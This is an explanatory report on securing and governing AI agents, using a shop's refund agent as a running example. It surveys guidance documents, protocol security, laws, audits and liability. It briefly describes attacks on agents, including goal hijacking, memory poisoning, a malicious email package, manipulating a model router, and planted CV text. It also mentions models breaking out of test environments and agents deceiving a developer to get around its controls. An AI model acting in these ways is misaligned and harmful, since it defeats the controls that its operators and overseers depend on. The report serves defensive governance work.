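IMDA writes that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and it worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Version 1.5 therefore advises companies to monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. If a shop's clerk approves 300 refunds in a row at two seconds each, the clerk is not reviewing them. Most companies could start measuring this right away with little effort.

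The same version adds advice on when to enforce rules in software and when to rely on instructions in a prompt, and on managing changes so that a small edit doesn't have large effects. It also warns about the loss of staff skills. If the agent handles every lost-parcel claim for two years and then fails, the shop may have no clerk who remembers how to judge one.

IMDA's framework consists of recommendations, and a company that ignores them breaks no rule. Other writers sometimes make it sound stricter. Kroehl, for example, writes that it requires each agent to have a verifiable digital identity.

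### International and industry documents

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI through its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. It was published in December 2023, before agents like the refund agent were common, and applies equally to a company that uses AI to forecast the weather. ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems and how to respond to them. It was still a draft in 2025, so if a supplier cites it, readers can check its current stage in ISO's catalogue. Because it is guidance, a claim to be "certified to ISO/IEC 27090" is suspicious at any stage.

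ETSI's baseline grew out of a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include a requirement to limit the system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. ETSI wrote the principles for AI in general. A supplier could meet the permissions requirement with an agent that can refund any order, because refunding orders is the agent's function.

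The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists 243 controls in 18 subject areas in its AI Controls Matrix. A large company can use it to send all its AI suppliers the same questions and compare the answers. The alliance also has a method for analyzing threats, MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers (Lotfi and Karim, *Securing Agentic AI*, 2026).

OWASP's Top 10 is shorter and deals only with agents. Its threats include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. A fuller OWASP catalogue has fifteen categories, according to Lotfi and Karim. The shop could work through the ten in a morning, asking how each might happen to the refund agent and what would stop it. For a small company, that is probably the best use of time that any of these documents offers. But the list doesn't rank threats by how much they would cost this shop, and a team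 that covers all ten may still miss a threat that isn't on the list.

### Who governs the agent protocols

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. That foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation earlier in 2025. Lotfi and Karim report that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, which has absorbed a competing protocol from IBM.

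This arrangement makes it harder for one company to change a protocol in its own favour once others depend on it. It does much less for security, because the foundations maintain the specification but nobody needs their permission to publish a tool that uses it.

Lotfi and Karim describe a package called postmark-mcp, which connected agents to an email service and worked properly for fifteen releases. The next release added a line that silently copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and it reached hundreds of organisations before its removal. A check at installation would have found nothing wrong. The shop would need to stay on one version and review each update before accepting it, which takes time that automatic updates are supposed to save.

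A2A's specification leaves most security measures optional. An agent advertises its abilities in an "Agent Card", but the protocol provides no way to verify them. A malicious agent could advertise that it processes insurance claims, receive customers' details and return invented results. The protocol also identifies only the immediate caller, so an agent can't use it to trace a request back through a long delegation chain.

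Engineers already have most of the parts they need. Lotfi and Karim point to OAuth standards that can record a chain of delegation, restrict a token to one service and tie it to its rightful holder. The protocols make these standards optional, so a shop that uses all of them may still have to deal with a courier that uses none. Making some of them compulsory would improve security more than another guidance document would, but it would also exclude older software, which is presumably part of the reason they are still optional.

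### Where the documents agree

The guidance is much the same, although the terms differ. An agent should have its own identity and as little access as possible. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The organisation should introduce agents gradually, watch what they do and keep records. The NCSC's advice and NIST's identity tenets are consistent with these recommendations.

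This agreement is reassuring, but it counts for less than a dozen independent opinions would. The NSA and CISA helped write both the Five Eyes guidance and the October incident practices. The Five Eyes agencies refer readers to OWASP's Top 10 and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Podala Narasimha also based his ten types of threat on OWASP's work. Several other documents may therefore share any gaps in OWASP's work.

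Most of the common advice is also decades older than agents. This counts in its favour, since the penetration tests and the PocketOS deletion largely involved old faults. But it also means the guidance agrees most on the oldest parts of the subject.

### Caution and faster adoption

The documents differ most over how quickly to proceed. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. NIST wants agents to be "widely adopted with confidence" and says its initiative will help to cement American dominance in the technology. China's government published its policy a week after the Five Eyes guidance. Crowell & Moring says the policy sets safety principles while promoting rapid adoption, in support of a national strategy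 that aims for 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030.

US agencies appear on both sides, which reflects their different jobs. CISA and the NSA deal with attacks, while NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Even agencies that wrote the Five Eyes guidance together present it differently. In its short summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. In its notice the same day, CISA (2026) recommends restricted access, layered defences and monitoring, but leaves out the limit on tasks.

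The two positions are closer than they sound. NIST argues that companies will hold back from using agents they can't rely on, so it treats security as a way to increase adoption. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that organisations would gain most from agents by deploying them thoughtfully and governing them well. The disagreement is about what to do while the overlays are unwritten and the protocols' security is optional.

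The Five Eyes advice, taken literally, rules out the refund agent, which handles personal data and moves money. But the agencies also recommend human approval for actions with serious consequences, which would hardly be necessary if organisations gave agents only low-risk work. Crowell & Moring read the guidance as telling organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. On that reading, the shop would first let the agent look up orders and draft refunds for a clerk. It would allow small automatic refunds only after seeing how often the clerk corrected the drafts.

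This is the better reading, and it is good advice. The shop loses a few months of savings but gets an error rate from its own tickets, which none of these organisations can supply.

### What the documents leave open

Nearly all the advice concerns single actions, but permitted actions can do harm in combination, as when an agent changes an address and then resends a parcel. Lotfi and Karim point out that this can happen without an attacker. In one of their examples, an agent in a hospital speeds up several discharges. Each decision is justified and passes a check on its own, but together the decisions breach the observation time that the hospital's rules require.

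Lotfi and Karim find no deployed mechanism that checks whole sequences against an organisation's written policies, and the tools they review mostly handle one agent at a time.

Model routing is another gap. Many AI services use a router, a program that chooses a model for each request, often to save money. An attacker may be able to word a ticket so that the router sends it to a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate. According to Lotfi and Karim, current frameworks for tracking where software comes from don't cover routers, and monitoring frameworks don't record which model a router chooses. A shop that carefully tested its agent on one model might therefore be unknowingly running some tickets on another. It can at least ask its supplier whether this happens and whether the agent can be kept on one model.

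Delegation between companies and the position of outside victims also remain largely open, for the reasons given earlier.

### Which document would tell the owner what limit to set

The shop's owner has a practical question: up to what amount should the agent pay refunds without asking a clerk?

ISO/IEC 42001 would lead her to put somebody in charge of the decision and review it. The Five Eyes guidance would lead her to require approval where mistakes are expensive. OWASP's list would remind her that a fraudster may try to get round whatever she decides. IMDA comes closest to what she needs, because it gives the example of a payment above a predefined amount, but the organisation has to supply the amount. Kroehl's machine-readable permissions have fields for such limits, but she would still have to fill them in.

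NIST's overlay for agents might one day recommend values for some settings, such as how long a credential should last. It is unlikely to give a figure for refunds, because £200 is a large refund for a bookshop and a small one for a jeweller.

She needs the figure for classifying incidents as well as for the payment system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the October incident practices give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. Unless someone has decided how much the agent may pay, nobody can say for certain whether a £300 refund was unauthorised.

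She can work out a starting point herself. Asking the clerk to review a refund is worth the cost when:

refund × share of refunds that are wrong × share of those the clerk catches > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs £2 of the clerk's time, 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and the clerk catches 80% of the wrong ones. The cost of a review equals the expected loss it prevents when the refund is £2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8), or £250, so the agent could pay smaller refunds without review. If 5% are wrong, the limit falls to £50. This assumes that large and small refunds are equally likely to be wrong, but large ones probably attract more fraud, which is a reason to set the limit somewhat lower.

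The shop also needs a limit on total refunds, because a fraudster who discovers the limit on each refund can make many claims just below it. If the manager checks the log every morning and the shop can afford to lose £2,000 overnight, the payment service should stop automatic refunds when the night's total reaches £2,000. At an average of £40 each, that allows 50 refunds a night.

The two percentages are the weak point, since no standards body can know them. The owner can estimate the first by having someone check a random sample of the agent's refunds for a month. She can estimate the second by slipping a few false claims into the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk approves.

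## Legal duties, certification and outside audit

No law requires the shop's owner to send refunds above £250 to a clerk, and she can ignore every published guide to AI agents without breaking any rule specific to agents. Some companies that train the largest models, however, already have legal duties to secure those models. Voluntary guidance can also become binding on ordinary companies without any change to its wording.

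### How a voluntary standard gains force

Guidance can become binding when a law refers to it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train the most capable models. Its engrossed text, which may differ in detail from the version the governor signed in July 2026, lets a state agency designate federal guidance that is about as strict as the Act. A developer can then declare that it will follow that guidance instead, after which failing to follow it breaks state law. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October probably wouldn't qualify, because designated guidance has to require outside audits and the practices only recommend them.

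**Regulators presume compliance from a harmonised standard.** The European Commission can ask standards bodies to write a "harmonised" standard for a law. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. ETSI's baseline for AI is a European Standard, but that alone doesn't create the presumption. Codes of practice don't create it either, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), although developers may rely on a code that the EU has judged adequate.

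Buyers and insurers can require security measures by contract. Card companies, for example, require shops to follow PCI DSS, a private security standard, and a shop that refuses may lose the ability to take cards. An insurer could similarly make human approval of large refunds a condition of cover. So far, buyers rarely make such demands for AI. In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 54% acknowledged gaps in how their governance covered suppliers' AI, but only 13% applied independent assurance or certification requirements, IT-Online reported.

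**A court can use published guidance to judge reasonable care.** In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of a tug, the *T.J. Hooper*, liable for the loss of a barge in a storm. The tug had no working radio, so its crew missed the weather warnings. No law required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but the court considered a radio a cheap and obvious precaution. A shop that gave its agent an administrator's key could lose a lawsuit on similar reasoning, even if most of its competitors did the same. Published guidance would help the claimant show that the shop should have known better.

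### What binds whom in December 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resistance to attacks | No. Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Yes, since August 2025 |
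| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and incident reports | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | No. Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | No. Starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Signed, but not legally binding |

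Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. The attacks it names include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, a category that would cover prompt injection. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

The refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and refunds for lost parcels aren't among them. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered.

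Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. One of the main reasons the EU gave was that standards were late, which raised costs for companies. Many of the standards and procedures were still being developed when the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

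Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the new duties even after those dates. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that sells agents may replace the underlying AI model several times a year, and the recital that explains this rule doesn't mention such replacements. Providers will have a reason to argue that replacing the AI model isn't a significant design change.

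A high-risk system can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected products generally. This applies only as far as the system's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

Article 55 covers models whose abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Omnibus did not change its application date. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define "adequate" security. The code of practice gives the most detail, and it lets developers set their own security goals.

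A shop with customers in the EU still has duties under other rules. The AI Act's transparency provisions, most of which took effect in August 2026, are meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection law requires security suited to the risk. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another customer, that law applies even though the agent isn't high-risk.

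DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. The Illinois law defines a large frontier developer as one that trains models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

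The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even the smallest company the law covers earns more than $1 million a day, so publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

The duty to report incidents within 72 hours also has a high threshold. Under the Illinois text, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft causes death or injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government quietly copied a model, the theft might not trigger a report. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

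California legislators have considered going further. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. California still had no equivalent of the Illinois audit when Illinois enacted its law.

Federal policy has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

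On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord sets out four layers of safeguards. Under it, companies monitor their models and prevent them from getting into other systems unintentionally. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. A board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the faults are fixed.

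The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A signatory that ignored it might still face some legal risk, because US consumer protection law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception.

In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *The Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte in the House of Representatives, is a discussion draft of a federal law and has no legal force.

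### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Suppose the company that sold the shop its refund agent advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would have obtained the certificate roughly as follows:

1. It chose a scope, such as "development of customer-service agents at the London office".
2. It assessed its risks, wrote policies and listed which of the standard's controls it uses, with reasons for leaving out the rest.
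3. A certification body, which is a company that sells audits against standards, reviewed these documents.
4. The body's auditors interviewed staff and sampled records to see whether the company follows its own process.
5. The body issued a certificate, normally for three years, and returns at least once a year for a smaller check.

The certificate therefore attests that, within the chosen scope and in the records the auditors sampled, the company ran a process that meets the standard. This is useful because a supplier with a working process is more likely to know who can fix a fault at night and to have recorded what it tested.

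The auditors check that tests took place and that somebody reviewed the results, but they don't repeat the tests. The certificate covers how the supplier manages its relationship with a company it rents a model from, but not the model itself. It also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

A security certificate's scope is easy to overlook. A certificate for the London office doesn't cover an agent built by a team in another city, although the company's website may show the same badge beside both. A buyer should ask for the scope and the list of controls, and whether a national accreditation body oversees the certification body, because anyone can issue a certificate. These checks don't replace a recent penetration test by someone who knew how the agent worked.

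### Whether outside audit improves security

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from companies documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work, and compares it to the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Supporters expect an outside auditor to find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose. To do that, the auditor needs access to the evidence, the skill to recognise a weakness, an agreed standard to judge it against and the freedom to report it.

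Outside access has already proved useful, since the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system found weaknesses that the company had missed. The Illinois text entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it hard to compare thousands of log entries.

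The text also refers to "materials" and doesn't expressly give auditors a right to attack the developer's systems. This could matter because an auditor who only read the instructions for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have concluded that the models had no internet access. She would have had to test the connection to find out that they did.

Auditors' competence is harder to establish. Illinois requires them to have demonstrated it, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the White House Accord, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one. Accreditation bodies check the auditors who issue ISO certificates, but the Illinois text doesn't assign that job to anyone. A register like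 the one AB 1405 proposed would at least identify the auditors, though being listed wouldn't prove that they could find a flaw in a sandbox.

Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year. Financial auditors have long had this conflict. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning millions of dollars a year in consulting fees from the company. The conflict could be worse in AI because so few companies are large enough for the law to cover that losing one client might cost an auditor a large part of its income.

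The agreed standard is the weakest part. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which largely means following the developer's own framework. If the developer commits only to keeping out criminal gangs, it can pass even though a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, and its signatories will develop standards at regular meetings among themselves. The government's own framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential in September, so outside auditors couldn't measure companies against it. A coalition asked Trump that month to release the framework, in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

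RAND's five security levels could fill part of this gap, because they describe attackers that every developer faces. The December assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that assessors can already use these levels to compare companies.

Someone also has to act on an audit's findings. Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and under the engrossed text even state officials receive a redacted copy. Developers must explain the redactions, but officials may still be unable to tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The accord is stronger on this point, at least on paper, because it makes a board committee responsible for making sure faults are fixed.

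The Illinois audit will probably show whether a developer keeps its commitments, but it is unlikely to show whether those commitments are strong enough. It is still an improvement on self-assessment, given how long Anthropic took to find its own models' break-ins. The most useful change would be to require tests against named attackers as well as a review of documents.

### The case against early mandates

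Opponents of early mandates argue that they would lock in immature practices. If a law in early 2025 had required every agent to have a filter for suspicious text, companies would have bought filters and auditors would have checked that they were in place. Yet later that year, researchers got past most of the defences they tested, including filters. A company using a design like CaMeL might have failed the audit because it had no filter.

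The EU's experience partly supports the critics. The EU set legal deadlines before the standards existed, found that compliance cost more than it had expected, and postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. Companies that prepared early may have spent money on methods that the eventual standards won't recognise.

The usual reply is that a law can require a result and leave the method open, as Illinois does. Developers there write their own frameworks, review them at least once a year and can change them at any time, provided they publish significant changes and their reasons within 30 days. Much of the security practice is also decades older than AI agents, so it isn't immature.

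Waiting also carries risk. Companies can already buy AI agents that screen job applicants, but until December 2027, Article 15 of the EU AI Act won't require anyone to protect those agents against text planted in a CV to manipulate them.

The reply is convincing for the older practices, but a law that lets a developer choose its own methods also gives the auditor less to measure, which is why the Illinois audit has such a weak standard. It makes sense to require the stable practices first, such as separate identities and logs that the agent can't alter, and to leave the choice of defences against prompt injection open until some of them have withstood serious attacks. The company should still set numbers such as the refund limit.

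### When an agent exceeds its mandate

An agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so it can't be sued or fined. A person or a company has to answer for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

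If the refund agent promises a customer £40, the shop should expect to pay, even if its instructions told the agent not to make that promise. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but if they decided the opposite, any company could escape its promises by having software make them.

If the agent pays £900 to a fraudster, the shop bears the loss first. It can pursue the fraudster, if it can find him, or the supplier, if their contract allows it.

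People who have no contract with the shop are in a weaker position. If a coding agent breaks into a stranger's server and deletes its data, the stranger can sue for negligence but would have to show who was careless: the company that ran the agent, the one that built the harness or the one that trained the model. The stranger can't sue under the Illinois text, because only the attorney general can enforce it, but it leaves victims' rights under other laws intact.

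The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged private property or lost private data without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a business's lost income, so it wouldn't help a company in PocketOS's position. The Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

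General law on contracts, negligence and data protection applies to AI agents, and it gives a fairly clear answer about who is liable when one company runs one agent. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate. They are right about rules written specifically for agents.

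The law is unclear about who is liable when agents from several companies work together. Suppose a shop authorizes a £40 claim, but its agent brings in a courier's agent that asks the insurer for £400, and the insurer pays. Under traditional agency law, a company can be bound by a representative who exceeds their instructions if the company led others to believe the representative had the authority. Courts haven't settled whether an agent's valid login can create that belief, or whether the shop is responsible for another company's agent that its own agent brought in. A token that states the £40 limit would help the shop, because the insurer could hardly claim it believed the shop had approved £400.

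The law is unsettled on who is liable when an AI agent causes serious harm, and executives are also divided. In IBM's survey, 20% said the deployer and the vendor should share liability proportionally, 14% would hold the vendor liable, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that doesn't yet adequately exist. Respondents also disagreed about who within the company is responsible for harm caused by agents. Only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer.

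A third of the executives expected to need contracts that define a vendor's liability for agents' failures. The shop can ask for such terms now. The contract could require the supplier to pay for refunds above the agreed limit if its software failed to enforce it. The shop would pay if it set the limit wrongly or gave the agent a key that bypassed it. The shop will need the payment service's logs to prove which happened, so the contract should also specify how long each side keeps its records.

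## Do organisations that govern AI early deploy more of it?

Companies that sell governance software and audits claim that organisations which govern AI well get more of it into production. If so, the clerk's approvals and the single-order tokens might pay for themselves, which would give the shop's owner a reason to adopt them besides the fear of a lawsuit. The published figures do show governance and deployment going together, sometimes strikingly, but they are much weaker evidence that one causes the other.

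### What the claim has to specify

A testable version of the claim would specify the practices, when a company adopted them, the outcome and the comparison group. One such hypothesis is that companies that give agents their own identities, narrow access, independent logs and written approval rules before the first agent goes live have more agents working two years later than similar companies that add these controls afterwards.

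Most of the figures in circulation come from surveys that ask executives to rate their company's governance as "mature" or "developing". These ratings are imprecise because one executive may be thinking of tokens and logs while another is thinking of a committee. The surveys also compare companies by the governance they have now, not by when they introduced it, so they provide very little evidence on whether governing early helps.

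Sponsors also measure different outcomes. Some ask whether agents have reached production, while others ask about speed, profit or whether the company later had to switch an agent off. If the shop launches the refund agent in March and withdraws it in April, the agent counts as a success on the first measure and a failure on the last.

### The Databricks figure

The best-known number comes from *State of AI Agents*, a January 2026 report by Databricks, which runs a platform where companies store data and build AI systems. The report claims that companies using AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production, and that companies using evaluation tools, which test the quality of a system's output, put nearly six times more into production.

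The data are records of what more than 20,000 customers did on the platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. These records have one advantage over a survey, because they don't depend on people's memories or their ratings of their own companies.

But "governance" here appears to mean using AI Gateway, a Databricks product that applies guardrails and usage limits to AI systems. A customer that governed its agents with another supplier's software, or through written rules and management oversight, would presumably count as ungoverned. The report doesn't say how many customers are in each group, what counts as a project, or whether Databricks allowed for differences in customer size and industry. If the figure is a simple average, a few customers with very large numbers of projects could also distort it. In a group of 100 customers, one with 1,000 projects raises the average by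 about 10.

It is unclear which comparison group the 12-fold figure uses. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) compares users of governance tools with "the average firm", but it compares users of evaluation tools with companies that don't use them. The choice of comparison group can change the result a great deal.

The ratio is likely to be large however well the gateway works. A company has little use for a gateway until it has AI systems running, so companies with nothing in production will mostly be among the non-users. A customer that does most of its AI work on a rival platform will also be counted as having few projects and no gateway.

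Databricks gives two accounts of whether governance or deployment comes first. Its report calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale. Craig Wiley, its senior director of product for AI, told SiliconANGLE that governance usually follows initial adoption, and that companies start to worry about it "once organizations have built enough that it starts to get nerve-wracking". If Wiley is right, companies buy the tool because they already have many projects. This reverse causation would produce a large ratio even if the tool never helped anyone launch a project.

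### A ratio of 12 from a tool that does nothing

Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers. The 100 large firms average 24 AI projects each in production, and the 900 small firms average two. Every large firm buys a governance tool because it has many projects to keep track of, and no small firm buys one. The tool has no effect on how many projects anyone launches, but the supplier can still truthfully advertise that users put 12 times as many projects into production as non-users.

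The ratio also depends on the comparison group. The average across all 1,000 firms is 4.2 projects, so users have only 5.7 times as many as "the average firm".

In general, the ratio combines two things:

observed ratio = (users' projects without the tool ÷ non-users' projects) × effect of the tool

The first part measures how different the two groups already were. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody knows how many projects the users would have launched without the tool. Very different effects therefore fit the same advertisement:

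| Users' projects without the tool | Users' projects with it | Non-users' projects | Effect of the tool | Observed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 24 | 2 | None | 12 |
| 12 | 24 | 2 | Doubles projects | 12 |
| 30 | 24 | 2 | Cuts projects by a fifth | 12 |

In practice, some large firms would not buy the tool and some small ones would. If 80% of the large firms and 5% of the small ones bought it, the ratio in the example would fall to about 6.4. The large firms would need to average about 62 projects, instead of 24, to bring the ratio back to 12. That is plausible on a platform whose customers include start-ups and more than 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

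An organisation's size affects how much it deploys. In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, respondents from the largest organisations were nearly twice as likely as the others to report scaling agents. That gap is far smaller than 12-fold, but the survey counted organisations rather than projects. Large companies have more departments in which to run projects, so the gap in projects could be wider.

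AI Gateway may still help customers launch more projects. Databricks could settle much of the question with records it presumably already has, by comparing customers of the same size and industry and counting each customer's projects before and after adopting the gateway. The claim would be far stronger if launches sped up after customers turned the gateway on but not at similar companies without it.

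### Surveys that found the same pattern

Several surveys link governance to deployment or profit. The most relevant to agents is *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman. Computer Weekly's *Domino Data Lab* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm BARC for Domino, a supplier of AI software. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) deals with profit. Deloitte (2026) says that successful companies build governance before they scale. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) gives the samples for KPMG and for a September survey by EY (2026).

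| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | What it compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schellman: audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | 525 US professionals involved in AI at companies with at least 500 employees | Mature and developing governance, as respondents rated it | 78% and 22% had agents in production |
| Domino: AI software with governance features | 639 directors and more senior staff at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue | Governance fully and only partly keeping pace with AI | 67.5% and 17.2% had agents in "governed production" |
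| McKinsey: consulting | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | Spending of $25 million or more on responsible AI, and less | Bigger spenders were far more likely to report that AI had raised operating profit by over 5% |
| KPMG: audit and consulting | More than 1,750 transformation leaders in 20 countries | Whether governance was part of everyday decisions | Better performance where it was |
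| Deloitte: audit and consulting | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | No comparison figure | 21% had mature governance for agents |
| EY: audit and consulting | 202 senior AI executives | No comparison figure | 98% had a formal policy, and 47% had bypassed their process for an urgent deployment |

Another survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran with Google Cloud, found early adoption of agents at 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

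These surveys agree with each other, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If Schellman's respondents were a random sample, the 78% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The problem is with the comparisons the surveys made.

Schellman compares the top of its scale with a group near the bottom. Across all its respondents, 46% had agents in production and 27% described their governance as fully mature. If those 27% are the group in which 78% had agents in production, the rate among everyone else must be about 34%. Companies with mature governance were then 2.3 times as likely as the rest to have agents in production, which is still a big difference but smaller than the 3.5 times implied by the published comparison.

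Respondents may rate their own organisations too generously. In the same survey, 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 57% had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% expected to pass without one. An optimistic respondent may exaggerate both her company's governance and its progress with agents, which would make the two appear related. Seniority could have a similar effect. A survey by Sinch (2026) found that 60% of top executives were very confident in their AI programmes, compared with 43% of the directors and managers who run them. Optimism probably explains only a small part of the 56-percentage-point gap.

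Domino's main result is partly circular. Its outcome measure, "governed production", excludes ungoverned deployments, so well-governed companies were bound to do better. A company running fifty agents without adequate governance scores the same as one running none, and 29% of respondents were scaling agents without the governance to manage them. Comparing all agents in production would have been more informative.

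Domino's survey also found that 75% of organisations with fully integrated governance reported that they now delivered AI significantly faster, compared with 23% of those whose governance was falling behind. Speed isn't defined in terms of governance, so this is better evidence, although respondents judged the improvement themselves.

Getting more AI into production doesn't necessarily make it worth the money. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Domino's respondents reporting better production capability rose from 88% to 93%, but the share whose returns failed to outpace their investment stayed at 57%.

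McKinsey's result concerns profit directly, but only a rich company can spend $25 million on safeguards, and it has probably spent several times as much on AI itself. That larger sum is the more obvious explanation for a larger effect on profit. McKinsey still concludes that spending on safeguards is "a key enabler of sustained value creation".

### Common causes and the case of banks

Companies that govern AI early may deploy more of it because they are well run, rather than because governance helps. *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026), an article on the trade site State of AI, points out that companies with mature governance probably also have money, good engineering teams, working identity systems and support from senior management. Any of these would help them get agents into production.

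The survey does not rule out the idea that governance slows companies down, although the article claims it does. A well-run company might launch 24 agents with strict governance and 30 without it, while a badly run company without governance launches two. The governed company would be far ahead, even though governance had reduced its launches by six.

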